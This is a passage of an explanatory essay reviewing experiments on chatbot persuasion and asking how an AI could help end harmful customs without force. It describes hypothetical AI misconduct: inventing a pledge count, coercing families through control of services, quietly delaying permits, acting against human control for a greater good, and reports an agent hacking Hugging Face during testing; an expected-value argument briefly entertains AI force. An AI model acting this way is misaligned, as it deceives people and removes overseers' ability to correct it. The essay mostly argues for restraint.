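Most of the opinions in Rosenfeld's survey data barely changed over decades. In experiments, a chatbot can noticeably change a person's opinion in ten minutes, though much of the change has often disappeared when researchers ask again later. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to write a fitting reply.

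### Correcting false beliefs

The best-known early result concerned conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether people believe these theories because they have never met evidence that answers their own reasons. Influential accounts held instead that the theories meet a psychological need, so evidence should make little difference. The researchers asked 2,190 American believers to describe a theory and what convinced them of it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then replied to those points over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

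Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20 percent on average after people talked to a chatbot, and the effect was still there two months later. Someone who started out 80 percent sure of a theory would typically end up 64 percent sure. Most participants still believed their theory afterward, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton cautions in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. The model didn't need to mislead anyone to have this effect, since a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of its claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

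Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on antisemitic beliefs in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one conspiracy theory about Jews. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about working from home. It also reduced belief by 9 points more than a statement that only told participants their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

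About half of the effect on belief remained after five weeks. Feelings toward Jews did not improve overall, but they rose by 7 points among the 266 participants who started out unfavorable. That improvement was no longer statistically detectable at five weeks. The experiment partly supports Kumar and Campbell's view that accurate facts about a despised group can widen moral concern, but the change in feeling was much less secure than the change in belief.

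### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots can also shift political opinions, which depend on values as well as facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position out of 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. On average, the chatbots moved opinion 9.4 points toward the position they argued for, relative to a control group.

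Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Special training also helped. In one method, a second model predicted which of a dozen draft replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than a point, though many people had feared this most.

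The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. It was 27 percent more persuasive than telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to use deep canvassing, which had worked in door-to-door conversations in the United States, was less persuasive than just asking it to be persuasive. One possible reason is that a chatbot has no personal experiences to exchange.

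Models that made more claims also made more false ones. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points. They made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. The average was fewer than 6 claims, of which 16 percent, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

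The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In principle, then, a developer could require accuracy and keep most of the persuasive power. But a developer that trained a model only to change minds would tend to make it less truthful without intending to.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

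*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released June 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or in competitions. The 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

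Speed explains much of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Opinions moved further in conversations with more checkable claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

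All the persuaders were strangers communicating by text. Moral arguments worked in Chennai when neighbors made them, so an AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater might still be less persuasive than a participant's relative.

The same preprint tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

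In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 could be chance. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

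### From opinions to signatures

The British campaign against slavery needed people to sign petitions as well as agree with them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on eight subjects, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. After about seven minutes with a chatbot, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The 12.8-point effect was fairly consistent across the eight petitions.

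The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. The ranking of strategies is more informative. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the techniques, including helping people plan how they would act, raised it by 23.7 points.

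Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. This suggests that a chatbot can change minds, as a pamphlet does, and can also help get supporters to act, as an organizer does. But the participants were paid to talk to it, and a real campaign would first have to get people's attention.

### Moral judgments and prejudice

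Experiments on moral questions are smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, arguing for leniency if they had rated the act above the midpoint and for strictness if they had rated it below. Both kinds of argument changed participants' ratings, and the changes had not faded two weeks later.

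This is weak evidence for a lasting change in values. Extreme first ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so the ratings could have shifted without it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random would have been a better safeguard. If the result holds up, an operator could use the same chatbot to make people stricter or more lenient.

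Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI Loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, studied prejudice with 658 white American adults. GPT-4o presented Latin American immigrants to some participants as fellow Americans, with or without a distinct heritage, and discussed technology with others. The first group became more willing to act on immigrants' behalf than the second, but the conversations had no significant direct effect on what participants did or on their beliefs about diversity.

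A chatbot can also play a member of a group that someone dislikes. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot posing as a typical supporter of the other party. Many people avoid such conversations with humans. Participants would spend nearly ten minutes contemplating their own death to avoid three minutes with a real opponent, but only five minutes to avoid the chatbot. In a later experiment with 1,069 people, 67 percent of those who had talked with the chatbot about immigration chose a real conversation with an opponent over three minutes of thinking about death, compared with 61 percent of the control group.

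The table compares the trials that questioned people again.

| Trial | What changed | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory, out of 100 | 12 to 17 points lower | Still present after two months |
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory, out of 100 | 13 points lower | About half left after five weeks |
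| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions, out of 100 | 9 points on average | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy opinions, out of 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donation from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | Not detectable after 4.5 months |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings, on a nine-point scale | 1.3 points stricter or 0.5 more lenient | 1.5 stricter or 0.7 more lenient after two weeks |
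| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans, out of 100 | 10 points warmer | 1 point after a week, possibly chance |

Changes in beliefs about facts seem to have lasted longer than increased warmth toward opponents. A participant who learns that a piece of evidence is false may have little reason to believe it again, while one who feels kinder toward Republicans goes back to the same news and the same friends. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Repeated conversations might also have longer-lasting effects than a single one.

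### AI as a mediator

An AI can also help a group find a position its members share. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a model for this and tested it with 5,734 British participants. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a social or political question. The model drafted a statement it predicted the group could support, then revised it after the members criticized it.

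Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the mediation. Sharing opinions with one another did not reduce division, so the mediation did more than show people where others stood. But a group can converge on a bad position as easily as on a good one, and it can represent only the people who take part. For example, a statement could have satisfied every planter in Jamaica without helping the people they enslaved.

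The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* found little research on how well AI mediation tools work. In the much harder setting of online discussions between ethnic groups in Afghanistan, an AI facilitator reduced both prejudice and anxiety about the other groups, according to *GroupEnvoy* (2026).

### The Reddit experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The forum's members did not know they were being studied. Some of the accounts claimed to belong to a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according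 to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

On this forum, people award a "delta" to a reply that has changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 AI comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats a claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans. The results behind that claim are unpublished, so nobody outside the project can check whether the comparison was fair.

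The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025 and said that members deserved "a space free from this type of intrusion". The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

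Inventing survivors and counselors was manipulation in the sense used here, because it deceived people about who was speaking and what that person had lived through. The deception may also have been unnecessary. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the believers changed their minds while talking to ChatGPT, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

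### Private opinions and shared expectations

Almost all of these experiments changed people's opinions one at a time, in private. Footbinding and dueling persisted partly because of what people expected of one another, and a private conversation does not change those expectations.

Suppose a chatbot talked separately to 100 mothers who all favored footbinding. In the 2026 preprint, 48 percent of participants who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI. At that rate, the chatbot would turn 48 mothers against footbinding. But each of them would still think the other 99 favored it and fear for her daughter's marriage. The chatbot would have replaced honest agreement with pluralistic ignorance. If the new opinions faded as quickly as those in the preprint, most of the 48 would change back without ever learning how many others had agreed with them.

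Lira Luttges and colleagues come closest to measuring expectations. Before their conversations, Democrats thought that the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when Republicans moderately favored them. Their estimates were more accurate after ten minutes with the chatbot. But the chatbot was less favorable to these products than real Republicans were, and it helped only because the Democrats' guesses were even further off. The study also had no control group for this result. And it concerned opponents' opinions, while a mother deciding about footbinding needed to know what her neighbors thought. The Saudi experiment supplied that kind of information.

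Mediation can produce a group statement that shows members what the others might accept, and a petition's total shows the public how many people have signed. But the petition experiments did not test whether the signatures changed anyone else's mind or conduct.

A better test would randomly assign whole communities to an AI program, as Diop and Askew compared whole villages in Senegal. The researchers would ask people what they thought their neighbors believed and would do, before the program and some months after it. They would also need to record whether people gave up the practice, since in these experiments it was easier to get people to make even a charitable donation once than to get them to do it again.

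## Which of these levers could an AI use without force?

When a chatbot persuades people one at a time, each of them still expects the neighbors to disapprove. Honor, movements, contact and institutions can change those expectations, but people developed these methods to use on one another. Suppose an AI concludes that a custom is gravely wrong, can talk to nearly everyone who follows it, and refuses to use physical compulsion, threats or legal penalties. Some of these methods would suit it well, but others depend on things it doesn't have, such as a reputation to lose or a son of marriageable age.

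### Can an AI shame anyone?

British gentlemen stopped dueling once they could refuse a challenge and keep the respect of other gentlemen. An AI could try to cause a similar change by expressing its own disapproval or by telling people what their peers really think.

An AI's own disapproval would probably count for little. A man can take a program's advice about his pension without caring whether it respects him, in which case the program is not part of his honor world. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed that a program controlled the interviewer were less afraid of revealing themselves than those who believed a human did, and they showed sadness more openly. That openness is useful to a doctor, but it suggests that a machine would be bad at shaming people. People who confide in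 one system for years may come to care what it thinks of them, but its respect would still mean less than a gentleman's, because a gentleman respected few people and a company can set a chatbot to admire everyone.

Reporting what peers think is more promising. Captain Bulkley's fellow officers shunned him until he fought a duel. A confidential poll of the regiment could have shown them whether most of them really despised him or privately thought he was right. An AI that ran such polls could therefore speed up a moral revolution in its late stage, when opinion has turned but nobody is sure that it has. About ten years passed between the founding of the anti-dueling association and the last English duel, and honest polling might have shortened that period. It could have done little in the two centuries when most gentlemen probably did despise men who refused to fight.

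An AI could also shame people on a huge scale by messaging the relatives, employer and customers of every family that kept the custom. This would be social pressure rather than force, since nobody would touch or threaten the family, but it would leave them little real choice. Villagers have limited time to shame a neighbor, and they have to live beside that neighbor afterward. An AI has neither limit, and a family couldn't escape it by moving to another town.

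Shaming also tends to hurt people who aren't to blame. When Liang Qichao made footbinding a national disgrace, women whose mothers had bound their feet were called "parasites". To use honor without bullying anyone, an AI would do better to tell people truthfully what those they respect already believe, without naming individuals.

### Pledges and honest counts

An AI could do more in movements, because much of their work is finding people who agree and telling them about one another. British abolitionists needed eight years to build 1,300 local societies. An AI could talk with every household in its own language within weeks and keep an exact count of the answers. But it could not replace someone like Demba Diawara, the Senegalese imam who walked from village to village to talk to his relatives. They listened to him because his own family would live with the result.

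A conditional pledge binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. Crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. The first pledges against footbinding bound their members at once, while they were still few and easy to punish. Local opposition destroyed the Chinese anti-footbinding societies of 1883 and 1895. Keeping the names secret until many people had signed would have given opponents less to attack.

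Choosing the target is difficult because families differ in how many others they need to stop with them. Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 15 would stop if at least 20 stopped in all, another 25 would need 40, another 20 would need 60, and the rest would never stop. A target of 20 would get only 15 signatures and fail, and a target of 70 would get only 60 and also fail. Targets of 40 and 60 would both succeed, but nobody can know this without asking each family how many would have to stop in all for it to join. A spreadsheet can then find the largest target that the answers support. An AI could take on the harder task of holding 100 patient conversations.

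Surveys can also reveal agreement that already exists, as they did among the Saudi husbands who underestimated support for women working. But to be honest, an AI that runs surveys has to publish the results that don't favor reform too. If it released only the favorable ones, it would be manipulating people even if every figure were true. Where most people support the custom, publishing the true figure may strengthen it. Members of small groups also need protection, because a report that 29 of 30 men agree will lead people to guess who disagreed.

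How much time this saves depends on how much hidden agreement there is. In the earlier example, where one more of 100 families turned against a custom each year, the families were ready by the 40th year to pledge to stop. Without a survey, they might not notice this for another decade, though a survey could not make them ready any sooner.

People also break conditional pledges. Members of the Free State Project promised to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed. The project reached that number in 2016, but most of the signers had not moved by the deadline. A pledge is more likely to hold for a custom like footbinding, provided that the organizer chooses the right target number of signers, because a family that gives up the custom gains from every other family that joins, whereas moving house is hard however many others do it.

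### A pledge among 1,000 families

Suppose the 1,000 families in a district marry among themselves and have the payoffs from the footbinding example. If a share x of the other families have stopped binding, binding is worth 2x and natural feet are worth 10x − 4. At first every family binds, so each gets 0. An AI offers each family a pledge not to bind its daughters' feet or let its sons marry women with bound feet. The table shows what each choice is worth at several levels of support, before and after the persuasion described in that example.

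| Families who stop | Persuasion | Natural feet | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | Before | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 400 | Before | 0 | 0.8 |
| 550 | Before | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 200 | After | 0 | −0.6 |
| 350 | After | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The AI should set the target somewhat above the tipping point of about 500 families. If 550 families promise to stop, each does better by keeping the promise than by breaking it, and the other 450 do better by following. About 50 signers could break their word before support fell back to the tipping point. A group of 400 is the smallest that loses nothing by stopping, but its members would still gain by breaking their word.

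A family loses nothing by signing if the pledge falls short, so in the model all 1,000 should sign. Real families may like the custom, distrust the count or fear that the list will leak. Suppose only 350 sign. The AI announces the number, keeps the names secret and releases everyone from the promise. It then spends a year explaining the harm and answering questions. If this changes the payoffs as it did in the earlier example, the tipping point falls to 125 families, and the AI can offer a new pledge with a target of 200. If the same 350 families sign again, every family, including those that didn't sign, does better by stopping. The AI can't lower the target of the old pledge instead, because those families agreed to stop only if many more did too.

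The AI could also lie about how many families had signed. If it announced 550 signatures when it had 350, and everyone believed it, all 1,000 families would stop binding feet. Each would end up with a payoff of 6 and might be glad of the result. If only the 350 signers stopped, each would get −0.5, and their daughters would have trouble finding husbands. Either way, the AI would have manipulated the families, because they would have based their decision on a count it had invented. A committee of villagers could make such a lie difficult by holding the list, publishing the names once the pledge reached its target, and letting any family remove a false entry before the promise took effect.

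The AI could also end up coercing people without lying. Publishing the names of families who refused would encourage their neighbors to punish them. If the AI also scheduled clinic appointments and put signers first, it would be using people's dependence on it to pressure them to sign.

Suppose human organizers would need three years to prepare the district, about as long as Tostan's program takes, and the AI would need one. If 60 girls reach the age of binding each year, the AI would spare 120 of them by finishing two years sooner. Their parents would still have to wait a dozen years, until the girls looked for husbands, to find out whether the other families had kept their word.

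### Translation, introductions and testimony

An AI can't provide contact between groups itself, because it belongs to none of them, but it could help their members meet. It could translate between people who share no language and introduce them through a task that needs both of them, as Iraqi football teams did. The average effect in registered contact experiments was small, though, and friendly feelings toward teammates often did not extend to strangers. Making introductions easier would bring a modest benefit to more people, but would sometimes spread harm where people met as rivals.

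Helping people give testimony seems the better use of an AI. Olaudah Equiano and Mary Prince could describe slavery to people who had never seen it, but most enslaved people had no way to publish their accounts. An AI could take down an account from a woman who cannot write, read it back to her for correction and translate it. Equiano's book of 1789 appeared in Dutch in 1790 and in German in 1792. Software could now translate such a book in minutes, so the main delay would be finding receptive readers.

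Readers of testimony need to know that the witness exists. The Zurich researchers' AI accounts on Reddit invented a sexual assault survivor, which is manipulation even if every detail resembles some real person's experience. Invented witnesses also harm real ones by making their testimony easier to dismiss. If machines could have written books in 1789, a planter's lawyer could have claimed that one wrote Equiano's. A system that collects testimony should therefore keep proof of where it came from, and let witnesses withdraw their testimony or hide their names if publication would endanger them.

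### Laws that people pass

An AI can draft a law, estimate its cost and look for loopholes. A careful drafter might have caught the loophole in Pakistan's 2016 law that rewarded killers for denying that honor was their motive. But drafting seldom took most of the time. The British campaign took 46 years to get from a committee in London to the emancipation act, mostly because it lacked votes, and an AI cannot vote.

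Some useful rules need no penalty, such as the British army's declaration in 1844 that an apology was honorable. An AI could suggest similar wording to a regiment, a school or a church. It might also give someone an excuse to refuse a custom. For example, a mother could tell her in-laws that the clinic's AI advised against cutting her daughter. That works only if the in-laws respect the clinic, and it is honest only if the AI gave that advice.

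A penalty that an AI drafts and a legislature adopts is still force, even though the AI itself has compelled nobody. But voters can remove the legislators, and later legislators can repeal the law. This safeguard weakens if the AI hides its part in the drafting or sends lawmakers thousands of letters from citizens who don't exist. It disappears if the AI imposes a penalty that no legislature passed, for example by quietly delaying building permits for families who keep a custom it wants to end.

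### The rules such a system would meet

Developers already have rules for some of these cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset when they find out, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. An honest survey easily passes this test, unlike the false count of 550.

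Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that even a slight push could make their opinions more alike. By default, Claude should not volunteer political opinions. But these honesty rules cover only what Claude asserts on its own behalf, so a human campaigner can still ask it for a one-sided essay, subject to separate rules about harm. Claude can therefore assist a movement's human campaigners more easily than it can campaign itself.

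Anthropic discourages Claude from acting alone, even if it discovers in the middle of a task that its client is running a huge fraud. A human employee might go to the police, but Anthropic asks Claude for "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior", because Claude may lack context, cannot always check what it is told, may be the target of a setup, and could repeat the same mistake in many conversations. Claude should usually raise its concerns or decline to continue. Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident that ethics requires doing so.

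OpenAI goes further in separating its models from moral causes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and that its models should not pursue it independently. OpenAI reasons that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts insisting on an ethical justification first as a violation.

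OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI rewrote the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found those prohibitions unchanged. He quotes a new warning against a model that "privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, such as regret over an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's later opinion as a decision the user has made.

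That warning applies to moral reformers, who nearly always believe that later generations will agree with them. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the update also added a principle about following relevant social norms. Following such norms is sensible in most conversations, but in 1820 they included dueling.

The two companies disagree about whether an AI should care about moral outcomes at all. In *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach because they fear that an AI with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must escape human control for the greater good. The opposite worry is that an AI without its own moral commitments would serve a slaveholder as readily as an abolitionist, unless its rules forbade it. Both approaches also depend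 on training that doesn't yet work reliably. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully follow the new guidelines, which appeared after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behavior in harmful ways, and it bans some kinds of social scoring. That last ban could cover an AI that rated families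 by their customs and caused them to be treated worse in unrelated matters.

Because Article 5 requires harm, it may not cover well-meant deception. A court might find that it did not apply if the false count ended footbinding and nobody suffered, although Anthropic's rules would clearly forbid the lie. The case against the system would be much stronger if the pledge collapsed and girls could not marry. A developer who relied only on the law could therefore tell itself that a kind lie is permissible as long as it works.

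### If the AI is wrong

An AI could be mistaken about which human practices are wrong, as confident and educated people were about eugenics. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. As OpenAI argues, intelligence alone does not settle how to trade one value against another. Anthropic warns that flawed training could give a model bad values without its being aware of them.

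In a rough calculation, the case for force depends on how long a mistake would last. Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure that a custom is wrong, and that force would end it today while persuasion would take ten years. If the AI is right, force spares people ten years of harm. If it is wrong, force does the same amount of harm each year until someone reverses it. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10, or nine years of harm avoided, and the expected loss is 0.1 times the number of years the mistake lasts. The two are equal if the mistake lasts 90 years. If people could undo it within 20 years, the expected loss would be at most two years of harm, far less than the expected gain.

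So the chance of error alone does not rule out force. The case for restraint depends on how hard the error would be to undo, and a system strong enough to abolish a custom against everyone's will could probably also stop them from bringing it back. The 90 percent figure is also suspect, because a system with bad values would use those values to calculate it. Persuasion can spread mistakes too, but people who have only heard an argument can still reject it, and most of the opinion change in the 2026 debating experiment disappeared within months.

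### One system and millions of listeners

Agreement among many people is good evidence only if they have thought about the question separately. Condorcet, the philosopher who wanted to free slaves gradually, showed this mathematically in 1785. If each of 101 people has a 60 percent chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 follow one adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will also be right only 60 percent of the time. An AI that replaced their separate judgments would therefore need to be right about 98 percent of the time to avoid making the group less accurate.

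*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models mathematically how such a group could get stuck. In the model, people learn from an AI while the AI learns from them, and both mistake their own influence for fresh evidence. With 101 participants, the group is certain to lock into a confident false belief if the people and the AI each weight the other's reported belief at more than a tenth of its face value.

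An example shows where that threshold comes from. Suppose 100 people each become one unit more confident that a custom is harmless. The AI adds a tenth of each person's change to its own confidence, so it gains ten units. Each person then adds a tenth of the AI's gain, which is one unit, as large as the original change. If both sides use a fifth instead of a tenth, the AI gains 20 units and each person gains four, and the gains keep growing with each round. With a million people, the threshold is only one part in a thousand.

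That certainty holds only under the model's assumptions, which real conversations may not meet. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* acknowledges that other forces pull people away from lock-in, and leaves open how they interact with the feedback. A woman who sees uncut girls grow up healthy has evidence that did not come from the AI. But such evidence may correct moral beliefs less often than beliefs about the weather. MacAskill has warned of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. If an AI had taught the whole world the moral consensus of 1700, it would have taught people to accept slavery.

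This danger affects the pledge too. If an AI persuades 350 families to sign and then treats their signatures as proof that it was right, it is mistaking its own influence for independent evidence. It would help to record what families thought before the AI spoke to them, and to have someone else count the signatures. People could also consult several systems with different training and discuss the question with one another before they sign. These steps would slow the campaign.

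### The cost of waiting

The people harmed by a slow campaign are usually not the people who decide its pace. In the district of 1,000 families, another 60 girls have their feet bound for every extra year the campaign takes. Most people would approve of a police officer using force to stop an adult from breaking a child's foot, so it is fair to ask why an AI should not use force too.

Besides arguing, an AI can tell a girl or her mother where to find a doctor, a lawyer or a shelter, alert human authorities where its rules permit, and openly decline to help arrange the procedure. Anthropic describes such refusal as acting like a conscientious objector. Refusal has limits too, because if every clinic, bank and bus company in a country ran on one AI system, that system could make life impossible for a family just by declining to serve them.

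The officer also acts under a law, answers to a court and can stop only the people within reach. Nobody can yet reliably distinguish an AI that is rightly certain from one that is wrongly certain, so a rule that let the first use force would also let the second. Some children would suffer because of that caution. Better ways of checking an AI's judgment would weaken the argument for caution, and Anthropic says it expects to give Claude more freedom to act on its own judgment as these methods improve.

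### Did these methods ever work without force?

Every moral revolution whose duration we compared earlier involved some legal compulsion, and Britain's campaign against the foreign slave trade relied on warships. A skeptic could reasonably argue that peaceful methods look effective because states used compulsion to complete the changes those methods began.

That objection is weaker for customs that people would like to leave. In Senegal, reported cutting fell in the villages with Tostan's program but not in comparison villages under the same legal ban. In the Saudi experiment, some husbands acted differently after learning a true figure, although the researchers could not penalize anyone. Conditional pledges and honest surveys suit these cases well because most of the people who have to change stand to gain if others change too.

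The objection is much stronger where one group profits from harming another. A planter who learned that every other planter secretly disliked slavery would still have wanted enslaved people to cut his cane. British abolitionists overcame the planters through Parliament, which could outvote them. An AI could have helped the abolitionists find witnesses, collect signatures and draft the act, while leaving the vote to people. In the American South, where slaveholders controlled the legislatures, slavery might have continued for decades despite the same help.
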